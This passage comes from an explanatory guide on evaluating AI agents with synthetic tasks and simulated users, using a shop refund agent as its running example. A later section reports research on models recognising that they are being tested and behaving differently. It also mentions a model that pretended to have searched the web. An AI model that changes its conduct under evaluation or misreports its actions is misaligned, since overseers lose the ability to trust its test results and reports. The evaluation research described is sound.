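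Telling the simulator to use only what the user would know may work better. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) examined how users respond when an assistant challenges their beliefs. Real users push back more after a challenge. The main simulator tested, a GPT model, changed its behaviour far less and objected mainly when the assistant was factually wrong. It sometimes corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. The instruction to use only the user's knowledge helped, but showing the model real examples did not.

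This matters for the shop's customer who falsely claims that a colleague has approved a refund. If the instructions mention that no approval exists, the simulated customer may give in as soon as the agent says there is none. The instructions should state only what the customer believes.

### Using several simulators

Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results with more than one model playing the customer. If the shop's new version beats the old one with one simulated customer and loses with another, the developers know that the result depends on the simulator. But agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than it looks, because most general-purpose models share the same faults. For example, if three simulated customers all reveal too much, the agent won't seem to need to ask questions in any of the tests.

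The additional simulators can be cheap. In Jain and Sandhu's comparison, the open model Gemma-31B followed all its instructions in 84.5% of runs and cost about 1.8 cents per conversation. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 86.4% of runs at about three times the cost, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 77.8% at about ten times the cost.

A simulator whose success rates are too high can still be used to compare versions of an agent if it ranks them correctly. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested ranking with nine agents, using about 1,000 real sessions with each to establish the right order. The simulator that ranked them best had a rank correlation of 0.67, which means it ordered 30 of the 36 pairs correctly, assuming no ties. The simulator with the highest overall score ordered about 26 correctly. Two versions of the shop agent would probably be closer in performance than most of these pairs, and so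 harder to rank.

### Checking the simulator

When the shop reads simulated conversations, it should check the customer's behavior as well as the agent's. Code can check some things, such as whether the customer named the pan before the agent asked. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) adds that a conversation can sound more natural and still be invalid, because the simulated user left out a request or supplied a fact that the original user never gave. If the shop reruns trials that the simulated customer spoiled, it should rerun those that passed as well as those that failed.

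An overall realism score can miss faults in a simulator. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately damaged a simulator in ten ways, for example by telling it to approve broken work, favour one agent or pursue a different goal. Four existing sets of measures detected between none and six of the ten faults. The behavioural index from the Sim2Real study detected none, because it compares averages over many conversations and doesn't measure whether a particular customer kept to their goal. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but the researchers had designed these measures in response to the gaps in the existing ones, and they counted a fault as detected if any one measure dropped. The shop could run a similar test by writing a simulated customer who accepts every answer and seeing whether its own checks detect the fault.

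Some evaluations are also partly circular. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) trains simulated customers for a service agent, then judges some of their qualities with the same scoring rules that supplied the training rewards. A high score on those rules shows that the training worked, but is weaker evidence that the simulated customers resemble real ones. Comparing the scores with human judgement helps. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), people agreed with a language model about which of two simulations was closer to the original user in 80.5% of cases when the model's scores for the two were one point apart, and in 97.4% when they were at least three points apart.

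Agents still need occasional testing with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the main conclusions hold. They also advise testing the simulator on different human conversations from those used to improve it.

For the shop, 20 people doing five tasks each would produce 100 conversations. If the agent succeeded in 60 of them, the margin of error would be about 10 points, or somewhat more because each person contributes several results. That is enough to detect a simulator that overstates the success rate by 14 points, but not one that is off by five. The participants should include people who write like the shop's customers and exclude the developers, who know which questions the agent will ask.

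## Does a synthetic set predict results on real use?

Suppose the shop agent passes 90% of its synthetic tasks. The developers may conclude that the faults that caused the other 10% to fail also affect customers, that a version scoring 94% would serve customers better, or that nine customers in ten get the right result. Each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | A check at the shop |
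|---|---|---|
| The set finds real faults | The same faults occur in real conversations, and the set exposes most of the known ones | List ten failure modes from real conversations that nobody used to write the tasks, and count how many the set exposes |
| The set ranks versions correctly | Several versions come out in the same order on real and synthetic tasks | Run the last five released versions on the set, and compare their order with how often staff had to correct each version's refunds |
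| The set estimates the true success rate | The success rates agree on a random sample of real requests | Have an expert judge 200 randomly chosen conversations |

A synthetic set can predict some results on real use but not others. For example, if all its tasks are easier than real ones by about the same amount, it may still rank versions of an agent correctly, but it will overstate their success rates.

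### What SynAE measures

SynAE, developed by Wang and colleagues, compares a synthetic set of agent traces with a real one. Its measures cover validity, fidelity and diversity.

Validity is the share of synthetic traces whose tool calls or outputs accomplish what the user asked for. By default, an LLM judge labels the traces. Its labels agreed with human labels on 100 traces with a kappa of 0.61, so a person should still check a sample.

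Fidelity is the similarity between the synthetic and the real data. One of its measures compares how often agents use each tool. Suppose that 50% of the real tool calls at the shop go to `get_order`, 30% to `issue_refund` and 20% to `hand_over`, while the synthetic shares are 60%, 35% and 5%. The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

½ × (|0.5 − 0.6| + |0.3 − 0.35| + |0.2 − 0.05|) = 0.15

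For the shares to match, 15% of the synthetic calls would have to change from other tools to handovers, which the synthetic set hardly tests.

Two sets can use the tools equally often but in a different order, so SynAE also compares which tool comes next. After `get_order`, real conversations might continue with a refund in 60% of cases and a handover in 40%, while the synthetic split is 90% and 10%. The distance for this step is then 0.3. SynAE combines the distances for all steps, giving more weight to steps that are common in the real data. It can also base the comparison on the previous two calls instead of one.

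SynAE compares the text of real and synthetic conversations by turning them into vectors and looking for near neighbours. Precision is the share of synthetic conversations that lie close to a real one, and recall is the share of real conversations that lie close to a synthetic one. If the synthetic set contains only realistic conversations about kettle refunds, its precision will be high and its recall low.

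SynAE can also run several test agents on both sets. If three agents succeed on 80%, 60% and 40% of the real tasks and on 90%, 75% and 45% of the synthetic ones, the average difference in difficulty is 10 points. The agents rank in the same order on both sets, so the rank correlation is 1.

Diversity does not require real data. Its main measure, the Vendi score, is roughly the number of truly different items in a set:

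Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise similarities, divided by the number of items. A set of four conversations made up of two different conversations, each appearing twice, scores 2 if the two have nothing in common. The 225 conversations in T1, a benchmark in which agents recommend tourist attractions, score only 9.8. When Wang and colleagues filled the set with copies of one conversation, the score fell to 1.

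A higher Vendi score is not always better. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues hid 90% of the words in the T1 conversations and had a model fill the gaps. The score rose to 25.0, but the share of final outputs that resembled real ones fell from 100% to 24%.

### Repairing a one-sided set

To show how a team might use the measures, Wang and colleagues removed 90% of the T1 conversations about certain types of attraction, such as sport and culture. They tried to restore the missing variety in two ways. The scores in the table are averages of several measures, scaled from 0 to 1. The complete T1 set scored 0.72 for diversity.

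| Data | Validity | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided set | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Keywords replaced | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Generated with Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Generated with Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Generated with GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

Replacing keywords was quick but created contradictions. A request for "art attractions" became one for "sporting attractions", while the assistant still asked whether the user preferred museums or concerts. The shop would have the same problem if it changed "kettle" to "lamp" in the customer's message but not in the order. Generating whole conversations avoided these contradictions. The conversations from GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three models, came closest to the original data.

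The case study shows that the repaired set looks more like the complete one. It doesn't test whether the repaired set exposes more faults or gives a better estimate of the success rate.

### Can the ranking survive when the tool calls change?

Wang and colleagues also hid smaller shares of the words, from 10% upwards, and compared how three test agents ranked on the original and altered sets. On T1, the ranking stayed the same at four of five levels. It was unchanged even with 90% of the words hidden, although the agents' success rates moved by 16 points on average and the sequences of tool calls changed. Wang and colleagues explain that stronger models still beat weaker ones when the tool patterns shift.

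On the tool-call benchmark BFCL, the rank correlation was only 0.5 at all five levels. The tools had also changed much more on BFCL, with a distance of at least 0.39, compared with 0.07 or less on T1.

These correlations are coarse because there are only three agents. A correlation of 0.5 means that two agents next to each other in the ranking swapped places, and a random order would score at least that high half the time. The agents ran on small models of 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which are probably easier to rank than two versions of the shop agent. The largest, Llama 3.1 8B, also wrote the reference tool calls for the altered tasks, which may have helped it keep its rank.

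All the "real" data in these experiments came from benchmarks, not from people using a product. Calculating fidelity requires some real data, so a team that has none can only measure validity and diversity. If the shop's developers aren't allowed to see the conversations, an employee with access could run SynAE and pass on the scores.

### Synthetic and human-made tests

Before LLM agents became common, researchers had compared synthetic and human-made tests of single answers. Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, had six models generate synthetic versions of six datasets, then ranked the same models on the synthetic and original versions. On ATIS, where a model has to recognise what an air traveller wants, the rank correlation was 0.94, which with six models means that only one neighbouring pair changed places. But scores on the two versions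 typically differed by about 24 points, so the synthetic set ranked the models well but gave poor estimates of their performance. Rankings were less reliable when models had to find names in political texts, with a correlation as low as 0.20 on one measure.

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, used GPT-4 Turbo to write new versions of two reading tests. DROP requires calculations with numbers in a passage, and CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation. The table shows the scores after a check that the questions were valid and had clear answers.

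| Model | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones. On DROP, the order of the models stayed the same. On CondaQA, GPT-4o rose from last place to first, and Llama fell from first to third. Part of the gap on DROP may exist because the human authors had to write questions that an older model couldn't answer, a requirement that didn't apply to the generated questions.

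Reviewers would not easily have noticed that the generated questions were easier. In a comparison, 16 language researchers accepted 81% of the generated DROP questions as valid and 78% of the human-written ones. The shop's refund expert could likewise approve every synthetic task in a set that is too easy.

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) evaluated synthetic questions as tests for systems that search a company's documents and then write an answer. Two of its four datasets contained questions that people had put to such systems at the software company Pega. The synthetic questions were a good guide to search settings, such as how many passages to retrieve. On the best measure, the average rank correlation was 0.84, which means that about 92% of pairs of settings were in the right order. But the rankings of language models often disagreed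 and were sometimes reversed.

The systems also consistently scored worse on the human questions. Many of these were vague, while the synthetic ones were about specific details and could usually be answered from a single passage. For the shop, this suggests that a synthetic set may be more useful for comparing two search settings than for comparing two models. However, van Elburg and colleagues compared only four or five systems at a time, and none of the systems had to carry out actions such as refunds.

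Other work on search suggests something similar. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that systems scored higher on synthetic queries than on real ones, but that there was moderate to high agreement between the two system rankings. In *AgentSearchBench* (2026), which tests searches for suitable agents, the main types of search method kept their order but scored notably lower on realistic queries, partly because the realistic collections did not always contain a suitable agent.

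### When one model writes, takes and grades the test

Letting one model write the customers' requests, run the agent and judge the results is convenient, but it can distort a comparison, as Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) show in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in four languages that models handle less well, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote a text graded its translations. The table shows the average ranks, where lower is better.

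| Translator | Test by Gemini | Test by GPT | Test by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each of the three models came first on its own test, and biased grading was only part of the reason. When an independent program graded the translations, each model still ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places better on its own texts than on the other two models' texts. When the models also did the grading, this advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

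Xu and colleagues suggest that a model repeats a few patterns when it generates inputs in a language it writes poorly, and then handles those patterns better than other models do. In a separate test with English chatbot prompts, the advantage was close to zero for Gemini and Claude and about 0.2 places for GPT-4.1. The shop therefore needs to be most careful with synthetic inputs that represent customers who write in less common languages.

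Selecting the most varied texts reduced the bias but did not remove it for every model. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend generating tests with several models and averaging the results. If the shop is choosing between Claude and GPT for its agent, a model from a third family could write the requests. Code that checks the refund records would remove bias from the grading but not from the requests.

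### Can models tell that a test is artificial?

A model may also detect a test and behave differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 complete traces from ChatGPT and from established tests of programming, mathematics, cheating and deception, and asked whether each trace came from a test or from real use. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the traces from each kind of test as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions and requests to create a file called `solution.py`.

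A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested while it works. When Williams and colleagues searched the model's reasoning, they found explicit remarks about being tested for good behaviour in 1.2% to 26.8% of the traces from tests of cheating and deception, in 0.018% of real conversations, and in none of the traces from tests of ability. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of tests of model behaviour.

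Training can increase this awareness. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one model's training. But the level depends on the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the model remarked on testing about as often in most of its safety tests as in real use. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting such remarks is an incomplete measure.

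For the shop, awareness matters most in tasks that tempt the agent to break a rule, such as a customer pleading for a refund above €100. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. A request to refund a brother's card may look like a test even when it comes from a real customer, so the agent would be equally suspicious in real use. A database with just three orders is a clue found only in the test. The shop could show a model a mix of real and synthetic traces, ask which are tests and why, and remove the clues that come from the test environment.

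### Replaying real conversations

One way to avoid artificial requests is to build the test from stored conversations. Williams and colleagues cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, because later messages respond to the old model, and have the new model write the next response. They count how often the new model misbehaves, then repeat the count on real conversations after release. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same rate as for real conversations.

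They tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, and their results bear on all three claims:

- Finding faults: The replay would have revealed the one new kind of misbehaviour they know of in these releases, in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.
- Predicting the direction of change: For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold, the replay predicted correctly whether it would rise or fall in 84% of cases. For disallowed content alone, such as sexual material, it was right in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for a set of prompts that had caused trouble before.
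- Estimating the rate: OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a typical error of a factor of 1.5. In the worst case for GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2.

The replay was no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, because many rates barely changed. Its largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the real product. It also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

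Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on data that may have changed since. For programming agents, Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses. A third model, shown a real and a simulated run, picked the simulated one as the real one in 11.6% of cases. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model could consult the original run, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only services.

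The shop could use the same approach to estimate how often a new version opens the wrong order, if it is allowed to process stored conversations and can restore the order records from the day of each conversation. Replaying one response wouldn't show whether the customer eventually gets the right refund.

### Combining a small real sample with a large synthetic one

Suppose an expert has judged 200 real conversations, and the agent has also attempted 1,200 synthetic tasks. Pooling all 1,400 results gives a narrow margin of error, but that margin does not reflect differences between the two sources.

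A safer approach uses the synthetic results only as predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes the method, called prediction-powered inference:

estimate = λ × (average prediction for U unlabelled cases) + average of (result − λ × prediction) for L labelled cases

The second part corrects the predictions using the labelled cases, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. The number λ determines how much weight the predictions get, and with λ = 0 the estimate uses only the labelled cases.

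*PERRY* (2025) points out an important condition: the method assumes a large collection of unlabelled observations, so invented cases need a different method. The shop therefore can't use its synthetic tasks as the unlabelled cases. It can, however, use real conversations for which it knows only the type of request, and let the synthetic tasks supply the predictions. There seems to be no published test of this combination on agents, but the procedure follows from the formula:

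1. Draw 200 of the month's conversations at random and have somebody with access judge them. Nobody may use these conversations to write synthetic tasks.
2. Let code sort the month's other conversations by type, using the order records.
3. Run the same version of the agent on the synthetic tasks, and calculate its pass rate for each type.
4. Use these pass rates as predictions, and correct them with the judged conversations.

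The invented results might look like this:

| Type of request | Synthetic tasks passed | Judged conversations passed | Share of 5,000 other conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund | 380 of 400 (95%) | 113 of 130 (87%) | 70% |
| Late request | 320 of 400 (80%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 20% |
| Partly delivered order | 160 of 400 (40%) | 11 of 30 (37%) | 10% |

The agent passed 152 of the 200 judged conversations, or 76%. Weighted by the types in the 5,000 other conversations, the synthetic pass rates predict 86.5%. For the 200 judged conversations, they predict 83.75%, which is 7.75 points too high. With λ = 1, the estimate is:

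86.5% − 7.75% ≈ 79%

The result is higher than 76% because, by chance, the judged sample contained more partly delivered orders than usual. The margin of error shrinks only from 5.9 to 5.4 points, about as much as it would if the shop judged 40 more conversations, because the type of request only weakly predicts whether a conversation will fail. Pooling all 1,400 results would have given a margin of only 2.3 points, but the result would have been lower, at 72%, mainly because a third of the synthetic tasks involve partly delivered orders.

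If a new feature has no real conversations yet, the shop might use its older features to estimate the gap between real and synthetic results. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) develops such a method, but it depends on the tasks being comparable. Vouchers may be too different from refunds for this to work.

The comparison by type also shows where to improve the synthetic set. Ordinary refunds make up most of the traffic, and the agent fails 13% of them in real conversations but 5% in the synthetic tasks. The expert should first read the 17 real conversations where it failed, note what the customers did that the synthetic customers don't, and have the developers write new tasks from the notes. The next estimate needs a fresh random sample.
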